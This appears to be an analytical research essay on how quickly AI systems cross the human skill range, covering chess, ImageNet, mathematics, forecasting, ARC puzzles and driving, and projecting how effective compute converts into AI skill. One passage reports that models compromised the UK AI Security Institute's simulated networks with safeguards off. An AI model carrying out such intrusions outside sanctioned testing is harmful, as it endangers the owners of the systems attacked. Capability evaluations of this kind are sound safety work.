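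Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives a crossing time of about ten years, but the dates in the study are 1996 and 2016. A diagnostic test's sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes it catches, and its specificity is the share of healthy eyes it clears. Fourteen specialists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The 1996 program scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it already caught more disease than the specialists but raised more false alarms. Google's 2016 program scored 97.5% and 93.4%. The twenty years therefore cover only the last part of the human range, and the data don't include the bottom of that range.

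The human scores for ImageNet come from very few people. Programs and people could make five guesses at what each photograph showed, and were marked correct if one was right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five volunteers scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. In 2012 a program called AlexNet scored 84.7%, above the median but below the best volunteer. The top human level is one person's score of 94.9%, reached after practising on a few hundred images. A program beat it in 2015 with 95.5%.

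*AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% error rate as average human performance and sets the superhuman level at half that rate. It sets the beginner level at about twice the human rate. By these definitions, programs went from beginner to superhuman between 2013 and 2017, which is four years instead of three, so the conclusion that they crossed this range quickly does not depend much on where the levels are set.

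### From years to research effort

A crossing that took forty years with one level of effort could take four with another, so it would help to know how much work the chess programs needed. The easiest input to count is computing power. If hardware had done all the work, then at Grace's 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling, the climb from 1,300 to 2,800 points would have required between

1,500 / 60 = 25 and 1,500 / 30 = 50 doublings.

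Each doubling is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so this amounts to 7.5 to 15 orders of magnitude.

Grace's 2013 study of six areas of computing found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. In chess, she attributed about half of the progress to hardware, though the estimates were very noisy. Half of the 1,500 points is 750, which would need 12.5 to 25 doublings of hardware, or about 4 to 7.5 orders of magnitude. Better software would then account for the equivalent of another 12.5 to 25 doublings. The total is still 7.5 to 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which counts both hardware and software.

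Thompson and colleagues collected data on 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that the computing power the programs actually used grew by 38% a year. Over forty years, that is an increase of 5.6 orders of magnitude, or about 19 doublings, which is near the middle of the range that Grace's figures imply.

Thompson and colleagues themselves give hardware more of the credit. In their data a tenfold increase in computing power goes with 242 more Elo points, and differences in computing power account for 88% of the differences in rating. But software was improving in the same years. A comparison that includes only computing power will credit hardware with much of what better software did. (In Go, computing power accounts for only 49%.)

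Experiments that hold the hardware or the software fixed avoid this problem. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, LessWrong user hippke describes running Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, on a modern computer. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 1990s machine and 2,689 with about 200 times the computing power, still 941 points below the modern program Stockfish 13. Hardware therefore explained 23% of the progress over about 25 years, and software the rest. For the shorter period from 2013 to 2021, hippke attributes 30% to 50% to hardware. The share falls over longer periods because an old program gains less from each further doubling of computing power.

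Because of the same diminishing returns, the figure of 30 to 60 points is too low for weaker programs. Grace took it mainly from versions of Rybka rated around 2,900 to 3,100, which no human has ever reached. In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson matched versions of the program Belle against each other and found that, between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, searching one more move ahead added about 200 points. Each extra move requires about six times the speed, so the gain was about 77 points per doubling of speed.

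Hippke collected results for Houdini 3, a program from about 2013, which plays at about 1,280 points when it searches 2,000 positions per move and about 2,780 when it searches 256,000. Seven doublings of the number of positions therefore produce almost exactly the gain that took chess programs forty years. The true number of doublings is probably higher, because hippke had to assume a rating for the full-strength program and because matches between copies of one program exaggerate differences in strength. Still, once the software was good, the human range in chess spanned only a few orders of magnitude of computation.

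*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) offers a figure in between. To study research on Stockfish, it converts rating gains into gains in efficiency by the formula

efficiency factor = exp(Elo gain / 143),

which makes a doubling worth 99 points. The estimates for the same 1,500-point climb then compare as follows.

| Source of the estimate | Elo points per doubling | Doublings needed | Orders of magnitude |
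|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, low | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| Grace, high | 60 | 25 | 7.5 |
| Thompson and colleagues | 73 | 21 | 6.2 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | 99 | 15 | 4.6 |
| Houdini results from hippke | 214 on average | 7 | 2.1 |

The lower estimates seem more relevant to the human range, because Grace's come from programs that were already above it. But the smallest estimate leaves out the work of writing Houdini. Stockfish 13 needs 0.026 seconds per move to play as well as Rebel 6 does with 21 seconds on the same computer, so about 25 years of programming cut the computing time needed by a factor of 800. Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, so the hardware was available 12 years before Rybka passed the human record and only the software was missing.

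If effective compute keeps growing by about one order of magnitude a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the increase of 7.5 to 15 orders of magnitude that Grace gives for chess would take 7.5 to 15 years. We have no particular reason to think that research or management needs the same increase, but the calculation shows that progress in other fields need not take the forty years it took in chess.

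Nobody can give the figure in researcher-years. Grace explained that even when a program has a single author, it is unclear how much time the author spends on it or how many of the ideas come from other people. For example, Robert Houdart wrote Houdini alone but credited two open-source programs with much of its strength. *Estimating Idea Production* measures effort by the number of tests Stockfish's developers run each day. This is a sensible proxy, but the records cover a period when Stockfish was already better than any human.

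### What practice adds to the human range

A reader of Grace's 2015 essay objected to the whole comparison because chess ratings reflect practice as well as talent. If training accounts for most of the distance between a beginner and a champion, forty years of chess programming are a poor guide to how long AI would take to go from ordinary to exceptional general intelligence. The reader wanted to know how fast AI crosses the human range when everyone has the same amount of task-specific training, for instance none. The reader also suspected that people choose games like chess for competition because players improve so much with practice, in which case games would exaggerate the human range.

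This is a good objection to using chess to measure how much human intelligence varies. It matters less for predicting when AI will outperform experts, because AI has to match the skill experts have after training, such as that of a mathematician with twenty years of practice.

But an AI may need much less effort to gain the benefits of practice. A person needs years to become a strong player, and the next person has to start again, whereas developers can train a capable general model on a new skill once and then copy it. A general AI might therefore cross the part of the human range that comes from practice much faster than chess programs did, since programmers had to build every improvement to those by hand. In a small example, programs took three years to cross the gap between the volunteers and the trained annotator on ImageNet, which was probably mostly due to practice. AI Impacts also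 mentions smaller training effects as a reason general intelligence might behave differently from the games.

### Whether general AI should follow the same pattern

AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples, and the ones it knows best, are board games. In a discussion of *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, one participant argued that chess is a biased choice because a problem has a long history in AI only if progress on it was slow. Problems that programs solved in a year or two leave no long series of ratings to study. Grace named a few such problems, including arithmetic and easy board games, but considered them particularly easy or narrow.

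There is also a bias in the other direction, toward short times, because we can only measure a crossing time once AI has finished crossing the human range. When AI Impacts first compiled its examples, robots were still at the low end of the human range at handling objects, and one researcher estimated that twenty years of work on grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level. Tasks like this would lengthen the average if we could include them. In 2015, Grace thought that machine translation and driving were also moving gradually through the human range.

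The six tasks in the table are not independent either. Programs reached the top level in ImageNet, retinopathy, Go and StarCraft between 2015 and 2018, all using deep neural networks. The crossing times in Go and retinopathy may therefore have been long partly because this method was not yet available. A new task should take less time now that the method exists, unless it needs another one that nobody has invented yet.

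Grace's two reasons why general AI might differ look weaker given this evidence. She suggested that hardware may have driven most of the progress in board games, but in her 2013 study she attributed only about half the progress in chess and Go to hardware, and hippke's experiments suggest a smaller share. Her contrast between brains and chess programs is also less sharp than it seemed, because Houdini gained an average of about 214 points per doubling, not far below the 250 to 300 that doubling a brain might bring.

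Self-improvement is a more serious difference. Chess programs never helped to write better chess programs, so people supplied the ideas throughout, and progress continued at the same pace when the programs surpassed human players. An AI that surpasses the best AI researchers could help improve itself. AI Impacts accepts that past crossing times would then be a poor guide to how long AI would take to cross the human range, but argues that the width of that range, compared with the distance below it, would still be informative.

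## How quickly general AI models have passed human experts

Chess and Go programs took decades to go from beginner to champion. General AI models, which learn many tasks from the same training, have covered a similar distance in a few years in mathematics and perhaps a year or two in forecasting. Most tests of these models don't show how long this progress took, because test-makers usually choose problems hard enough for experts and rarely record when a model first matched ordinary people. Mathematics and forecasting are partial exceptions.

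### Mathematics

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a collection of problems from American high-school competitions. The researchers also gave problems to a few people. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics solved about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. Each score comes from one person, and the student was surely better at mathematics than the average adult, but the two scores span a good part of the human range.

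| Date | Result | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The best language models solve about 7% of MATH | Far below the student |
| June 2022 | Google's Minerva solves 50% of MATH | Above the student |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 solves about 95% of a sample from MATH | Above the medallist |
| July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind score 35 out of 42 on the olympiad's problems | Gold medal, though several contestants got full marks |
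| October 2026 | An OpenAI model proves the local smoothing conjecture | Open since 1991 |
| November 2026 | A mathematician and Anthropic's Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | Open since 1859 |

Models took a little over two years to go from the student's level to the medallist's. The sample from MATH is now so easy for them that the testing company Artificial Analysis lists it as a "legacy" test in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

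FrontierMath, made by the research group Epoch AI, is much harder. A typical problem takes a specialist in its field several hours, and the hardest take days. When Epoch AI introduced the test in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of Tier 4, the hardest part (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of Tier 4 and 50% of the easier tiers (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). By September 2026 models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

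The last jump is hard to interpret because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems. A model cannot score on a problem with a wrong official answer, so some of the increase may come from the corrections. OpenAI also paid for the test and has access to most of the problems, but this does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro much. On the problems that Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI, the model scored lower than on the rest in the easier tiers (42% against 52%) and higher in Tier 4 (55% against 25%), though both differences could be chance. FrontierMath measures only the top of the human range, since it has no problems that an ordinary person could solve.

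In June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Four months later, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had settled some of the best-known open questions in mathematics and computer science. Yang Liang (2026) explains the background in the Chinese outlet DoNews. One result concerns the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 and which holds that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, and the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only in 2025. Another proof refuted the exponential time hypothesis,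 an assumption used in hundreds of papers about how long a basic problem of logic takes to solve.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

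AI went from the student's level on MATH, a fairly ordinary mathematical ability, to the Riemann hypothesis in about four and a half years. The part after olympiad gold took sixteen months. This is the clearest case so far of a general model crossing most of the human range, and it took about a tenth as long as in chess.

Recent results don't show that AI now does everything in mathematics better than people. Alpöge guided the approach to the proof for a while, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems in October, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, which is far more than any mathematician could do in the time but leaves most of the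 problems open.

Explaining a proof is also a different skill from finding one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a 265-page guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the release, the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

### Forecasting

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it selects for their excellent records, with a team of the ten best AI programs ("bots"). Most bots combine a general model with a news search and some instructions. Both teams give probabilities in answer to questions such as "How many vehicles will Tesla deliver globally in Q1 2026?"

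Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains the scoring. Each forecast earns the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that actually happened. Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. To compare two teams on a question, Metaculus takes the difference and multiplies it by 100:

score = 100 × [ln *p*(bots) − ln *p*(professionals)],

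where *p* is the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. (Questions with a numerical answer use a probability density instead.) A negative score means that the professionals did better.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03 against the professionals over 93 questions. This means the professionals gave the actual outcome about exp(0.2003) = 1.22 times as much probability, for example 61% where the bots gave 50%. In the summer of 2026, the bots averaged −0.26 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), which is equivalent to the professionals giving 50.13% where the bots gave 50%. A gap this small could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

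Nearly all of the improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, when the bots scored −1.25. Before that, the gap between bots and professionals had widened, from scores of −11.3 and −8.9 in the second half of 2024 to −17.7 and −20.03 in the first half of 2025. Metaculus suggests that the multiple-choice and numerical questions it added in 2025 were hard for the bots, and that the professionals got better with practice. The bots seem to have been improving throughout, even while the gap widened. One that kept using the model GPT-4o fell from 4th of 55 bots to 82nd of 96 in under a year as others overtook it.

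The spring tournament had fewer multiple-choice questions, but this explains little. If we reweight their 2025 scores to match the 2026 mix of question types, the bots still trail by about 18 points.

Some individual professional forecasters still beat every bot. In 2025, all ten did. Metaculus found that nine still did in spring 2026, and according to Wilson, four did by the summer. So the best bots are about level with excellent forecasters, but no bot has clearly passed the best human.

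Metaculus compares bots only with professionals, so these results can only show when models reach the top of the human range. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also compares models with the general public. It scores forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger of the institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd on the leaderboard. A year earlier it had been second, ahead of every model. The best model scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. If the trend at the time continued, models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

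AI models matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Models had passed the public sometime between October 2024 and October 2025, so they took about nine to twenty-one more months to match superforecasters.

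This crossing time is less certain than it looks. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the institute has to use statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Half of the score comes from questions on prediction markets, and for these the test gives many systems the market price. GPT-4.5, the leading model of 2025, mostly copied it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they received and that none had reliably beaten it. A system that copies the price well will therefore come close to the superforecasters without much skill of its own. The other half of the test consists of questions about statistics such as inflation rates. It avoids this problem, and AI had matched the superforecasters on it by May 2026. But answering these questions involves looking up data and calculating past frequencies,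 which one would expect a computer to do well.

Results from an open forecasting contest show the same trend. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's own bot came 37th among the 51 most active forecasters in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup. A year later, bots took the first two places, and AFP noted in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won before. The winners were different and more elaborate bots, so the improvement did not come from better models alone. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville has been working with a company that makes forecasting bots, but the change of mind fits the scores.

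### Puzzles and hacking

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are manageable for people but hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. The newer ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

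Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, in results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so almost a third of the 100% score depended on the software around the model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

Because ordinary people can do these puzzles, the scores show when AI entered the human range but not how long it took to cross it. They also show that a skill can be missing for years and then appear within months, and that it can appear late. In March 2026, models that could solve some of the hardest problems in FrontierMath could hardly begin a game that people work out for themselves.

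Progress in hacking has been about as fast. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. In December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. They worked unaided, but their safeguards were off, no one was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them some extra access. The two results are eight months apart, but the networks differ in difficulty and don't correspond to levels of human skill, so we can't use that gap to work out how long models took to cross the human range.

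### Driving and code that people would accept

In 2015, Grace described driving as one of the skills in which AI was moving gradually through the human range, and it still is eleven years later. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

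Most human drivers would have understood what the patrol cars were doing. So Waymo's cars are much better than the average driver in ordinary traffic, probably because they do not get tired, drunk or distracted, but worse in some rare situations. Alexander noticed the same pattern in self-driving cars in 2017, although their average performance has improved a great deal since then. Developers would also make slower progress on driving than on the other tasks, because mistakes kill people and rare situations take many miles to find. A company cannot release a car that fails one time in a hundred, whereas a mathematician can throw away 99 bad proofs to get one good one.

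Progress also looks slow in writing software that other people want to keep, but the evidence is thinner. The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The test was only a month old by then, which is too new to show that progress is slow. Artificial Analysis already lists an earlier version, FrontierCode 1.1, among its legacy tests, which suggests that the makers keep raising the standard. Without scores for human programmers, we also cannot tell from this score where in the human range the model is.

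### Why the recent crossings are so short

The card game Slay the Spire is probably the nearest equivalent to the old game records. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best general models took six months to go from struggling with it to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. This is well short of the best human play, but chess programs took much longer to make comparable progress, even though their developers worked on nothing else.

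Faster growth in computing power and better algorithms must explain part of the difference. But even if effective compute for chess had grown as fast as it now does for general models, the climb would have taken 7.5 to 15 years by Grace's figures. Mathematics took four and a half years and forecasting less than two, so something else must also have sped up progress in those two fields.

A plausible explanation for how quickly general models have passed experts in some fields is that, before being tested, they have already absorbed much of what experts have written. This would help a lot in mathematics, where the literature is enormous, and very little in an unfamiliar game without instructions. That fits the late arrival of ARC-AGI-3 scores.

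The gaps between skill levels may also be smaller in forecasting than they were in chess, because the future is partly unpredictable and on many questions nobody can do much better than the professionals. If the public and the superforecasters are close, a model that improves at a modest pace will go from one level to the other quickly. Bastani and colleagues estimated an improvement of 0.016 points a year, and at that rate the best model would close the remaining 0.02-point gap with the superforecasters in fifteen months. Unpredictability also makes it hard to tell when AI becomes clearly superhuman at forecasting, since even a perfect reasoner would not know the result of a fair coin toss.

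Other tests have a ceiling because they run out of problems. A model that scores 94% on FrontierMath might be slightly better than the specialists who wrote it or vastly better. Test-makers also choose problems that are slightly too hard for current models, then replace the test when models succeed. Each test covers a narrow band of difficulty, so scores on it can rise quickly even if models are improving steadily. I would therefore put more weight on the four and a half years in mathematics, which span several tests, than on the eight months between the first and latest scores on ARC-AGI-3.

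Open problems have no such ceiling. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer test of 68 problems, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Solving any of them goes beyond what mathematicians had managed, so a test like this can measure AI ability past the human range.

The speed of progress may also depend on how easily answers can be checked. When a computer can recognize a correct answer, as in mathematics, hacking and puzzles, developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the local smoothing conjecture. That proof had a computer-checked version within a day, while a theoretical physics result from the same announcement went to experts for review. If AI advances quickly mainly on tasks with automatic checks, its record in mathematics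 will be a poor guide to how fast it will cross the range of human ability in management or in choosing research projects.

Forecasting makes me doubt that quick, automatic checking is strictly necessary. AI reached the level of professional forecasters even though forecasts can only be checked after weeks or months and each event happens only once. Developers can have models practise on past events, but only those whose outcomes the model doesn't already know. Forecasting is only a partial counterexample, though, because every forecast eventually has a clear right answer.

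### Whether uneven skills delay a general crossing

Even closely related skills do not improve together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, on an index combining many tests, GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. If the scales are comparable, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two skills is wider than its four-point lead over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the overall index.

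Real jobs combine many skills, and the weakest one can hold back the rest. Epoch AI gave six models eleven realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart concluded that AI could "not yet" automate the organization. This was in October 2026, the same month OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture.

AI's uneven skills clearly delay the date when it matches people at everything. Whether they also lengthen the step from there to clearly superhuman AI depends on which skills come last. Progress on driving has been slow, but it began so early that AI may well be clearly superhuman at driving before it is at the last skill, in which case driving would not delay clearly superhuman AI overall.

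The general crossing would be long only if AI reached human level late in some skill and then improved slowly at it. None of the tests above has found such a skill, but they would probably miss it. It would most likely have few written examples and no clear right answer, and people would learn only years later whether a decision was good. Running a large organization is one example, and choosing a long-term research programme may be another. Nobody has a benchmark that could show when AI reached the level of an ordinary manager or scientist, let alone the best.

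## The gap measured in computing power and human skill

Where benchmarks are missing, some forecasters measure the remaining gap indirectly. They estimate how fast effective compute is growing and how much skill each tenfold increase adds, then calculate how long AI would need to gain a given amount of skill.

### How fast effective compute grows

Genewein and colleagues get their estimate of about one order of magnitude a year by multiplying three trends. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, developers spend about 2.5 times as many dollars on it, and better algorithms make each unit about three times as effective:

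1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25.

They round this down to ten, which is at the low end of published estimates. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses 15-fold growth a year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

Estimates of growth in computing power are fairly close. The first two trends together give 3.75-fold growth a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about fivefold for the largest training runs. Estimates of the gain from algorithms differ much more.

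*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives one of the lowest estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency, about 2.1-fold a year. It attributes 88% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If this is right, a developer who stopped training bigger models would also lose much of the growth in efficiency.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses data from the research group METR on the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. It calculates how fast effective compute must have grown to explain the increase in task length, removes the growth in computing power, and attributes the remaining 3.5-fold growth a year to algorithms. But its estimate of how task length responds to computing power relies on only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

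Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. The highest figure is in the title of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60 per Year*, which concerns the yearly fall in the computing power needed to match a level that leading models have already reached. The essay acknowledges that its results span a very wide interval and are sensitive to choices that should not matter much.

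If we combine each estimate with fivefold growth in computing power, we get the following rates.

| Source of the algorithmic estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | 10.5-fold | 1.0 |
| Genewein and colleagues | 3-fold | 15-fold | 1.2 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 17.5-fold | 1.2 |
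| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 30-fold | 1.5 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60 per Year* | 60-fold | 300-fold | 2.5 |

The last row is a poor guide to progress past the best human, because nobody can catch up with a level that no AI has reached. The other estimates are between 1.0 and 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, so Greenblatt's 1.2 seems reasonable for now.

### What six orders of magnitude would buy

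In June 2025 Greenblatt tried to convert effective compute into human terms, starting from the point when AIs can do all of an AI company's research. From then on, better algorithms could let the company run more copies of its AI, run each copy faster, or make each copy smarter. Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute could give the company three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and more skilled.

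Greenblatt measures the gain in skill in two ways. The first is rank within a profession, where going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement. For an AI that is already the best, a further tenfold improvement means being as good as the best person on ten Earths. He thinks an order of magnitude more effective compute produces a 20-fold improvement. The second is standard deviations of skill among people in the profession, and he expects a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude.

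Greenblatt applies this to an increase of six orders of magnitude, his median guess for the first year after AI takes over the research.

| | At the start | After six orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of human workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Skill in AI research, by rank | 10th best human | Best person on 10 million Earths |
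| Skill in AI research, by SDs | 0.5 below the best human | 6.7 above the best human |
| Skill in other research, by SDs | 1 below the best human | 6.2 above the best human |

Six threefold increases multiply the number of copies by 729, which Greenblatt rounds to 1,000, and six 1.25-fold increases multiply the speed by 3.8, which he rounds to 4. Six 20-fold improvements in rank make a 64-million-fold improvement, or nearly eight orders of magnitude. The AI uses one order of magnitude to get from tenth best to best, which leaves about seven. In SDs, the gain is 6 × 1.2 = 7.2. Greenblatt subtracts the AI's shortfall at the start and gets about 6 SDs above the human range.

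### Why rank and SDs disagree at the top

In a profession of 2 million people, somebody 3 SDs above the median ranks about 2,700th and somebody 4 SDs above ranks 63rd, about a 43-fold improvement. The best person is at about 5 SDs. Finding somebody at 6 SDs would mean searching about 500 Earths, and finding somebody at 7 SDs would mean searching about 400,000, or 800 times as many. The improvement in rank grows with each further SD, whereas in the rank model it is 20-fold every time.

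In mathematical terms, if *x* is the number of orders of magnitude gained and *a* is a constant, the share of people who are still better than the AI falls roughly as

10^(−*ax*) in the rank model and 10^(−(*ax*)²) in the SD model.

After six orders of magnitude, the rank model puts the AI level with the best person on 1 million to 10 million Earths, depending on the field. The SD model puts it much further out, at about 11 SDs above the median. By the normal distribution, we would have to search more than 10²¹ Earths to find such a person. Greenblatt doubts that anyone could be born that far above the median, since human variation probably ends at around 7 to 9 SDs, so the Earths are only a way to picture the distance.

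Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall, though he suspects the rank model is more accurate close to the best humans, where the SD model predicts faster progress than AI has historically made. He uses Go to argue against the rank model at higher levels. He estimates that the best Go program that developers could build today would be three to eight orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond the first program to beat the best human, and he thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. At three orders of magnitude, the rank model predicts a program only as good as the best player from 8,000 Earths, which does look far too low. But at eight, it predicts one as good as the best player from 25 billion Earths, so the example counts against the rank model only if the true gap is below about seven orders of magnitude.

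### Where the 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt describes the figure as "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". Part of the evidence is a comparison of two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams with a known spread of human scores. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 SDs on the SAT (the American college admissions test), 1.2 on the law school equivalent, 1.0 and 1.4 on the two parts of the graduate school test, and 1.9 on a calculus exam, an average of 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude.

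Greenblatt found something similar for OpenAI's later models o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each scored about one standard deviation higher than the one before in programming contests and in a mathematics competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computing power as o1, and Greenblatt assumes a similar ratio for the step before. Contests and exams have clear right answers, though, so they may show faster progress than research or management would.

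AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, suggests a much steeper slope. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, it rose from 2,400 Elo points, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human, to 4,000, somewhat above the best. That is about 1.9 SDs for less than three times the computing power, or around 4 SDs per order of magnitude. Greenblatt discounts this figure because comparing two moments in one run can make progress look misleadingly fast, and because a larger version of the program seems to have needed more computing power to reach the same two levels. He also thinks the slope might be closer to 1 SD per order of magnitude if the program could not search ahead during play.

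Estimates based on brain size are the highest. Greenblatt's version of Grace's chess calculation yields 6 SDs of IQ for a tenfold larger brain, or 3 if a model ten times larger also needs ten times as much training data. Two other essays give similar figures. *Intelligence Scales as the Logarithm of Compute and Data* finds that the human range from 3 SDs below average to 3 above spans nearly two orders of magnitude of effective training compute, or a little over 3 SDs per order of magnitude.

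*How Wide Is Human-Level Intelligence?* takes an estimate of how much people's neuron counts vary and increases it until it would account for all differences in intelligence. On that basis, the greatest genius among 10 billion people, who is 6.5 SDs above the median, has six times the median person's "effective parameter count". If training data grows in step with the model, a sixfold larger model takes 36 times the computing power to train, so the slope would be about 4 SDs per order of magnitude of computing power. Because extrapolating from brains has the weaknesses described earlier, Greenblatt gives more weight to the record of AI, but the brain figures are part of why he settles on a slope slightly above 1 SD.

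Chess lets us check the slope on both sides of the human maximum. At Grace's rough figure of 300 Elo points per SD, the data from Thompson and colleagues imply a gain of 0.8 SDs per order of magnitude of computing power, and hippke's Houdini results imply about 2.4. Greenblatt's 1.2 falls between them. But programs that were already stronger than any human gained only 0.3 to 0.7 SDs per order of magnitude. If the same is true of general AI, 1.2 is too optimistic for the distance that Greenblatt wants to measure.

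### Newer measurements

Ho and colleagues tested whether progress looks steady over many benchmarks at once. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Because many models took several of the same tests, the researchers could place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, even though no model took every test.

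The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and the trend was nearly linear. Effective compute grew exponentially over the same years, so each order of magnitude added about the same amount of capability. This supports the shape of Greenblatt's conversion, but the scale includes no human scores, so it can't test the figure of 1.2 SDs.

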